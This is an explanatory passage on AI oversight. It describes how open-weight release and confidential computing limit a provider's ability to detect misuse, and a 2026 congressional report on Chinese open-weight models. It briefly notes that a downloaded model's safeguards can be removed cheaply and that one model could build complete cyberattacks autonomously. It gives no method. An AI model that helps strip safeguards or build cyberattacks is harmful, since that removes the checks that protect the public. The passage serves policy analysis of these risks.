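A company that hosts a model can log requests, ban a customer who uses it to write malware, add a safeguard quickly or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine. Since the best models that run on a single graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models, Epoch AI concludes that new capabilities are likely to become "widely available and unrestricted" within that time, which limits what regulators can do. Confidential computing also weakens oversight. The operator can still switch the model off but cannot read requests, so it can check them for misuse only with automatic filters inside the protected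 machine.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised the same problem in a November report on Chinese open-weight models. A downloaded model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without any sign of its origin, and replacing it can take months. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of a model that Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. These dangers come from publishing the weights, whether they run on a laptop or on rented servers, though the owner of a rented server can cut off a customer. The committees focus on China, but American open-weight models would be just as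 hard to recall. Building such models is one of the committees' remedies, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim.
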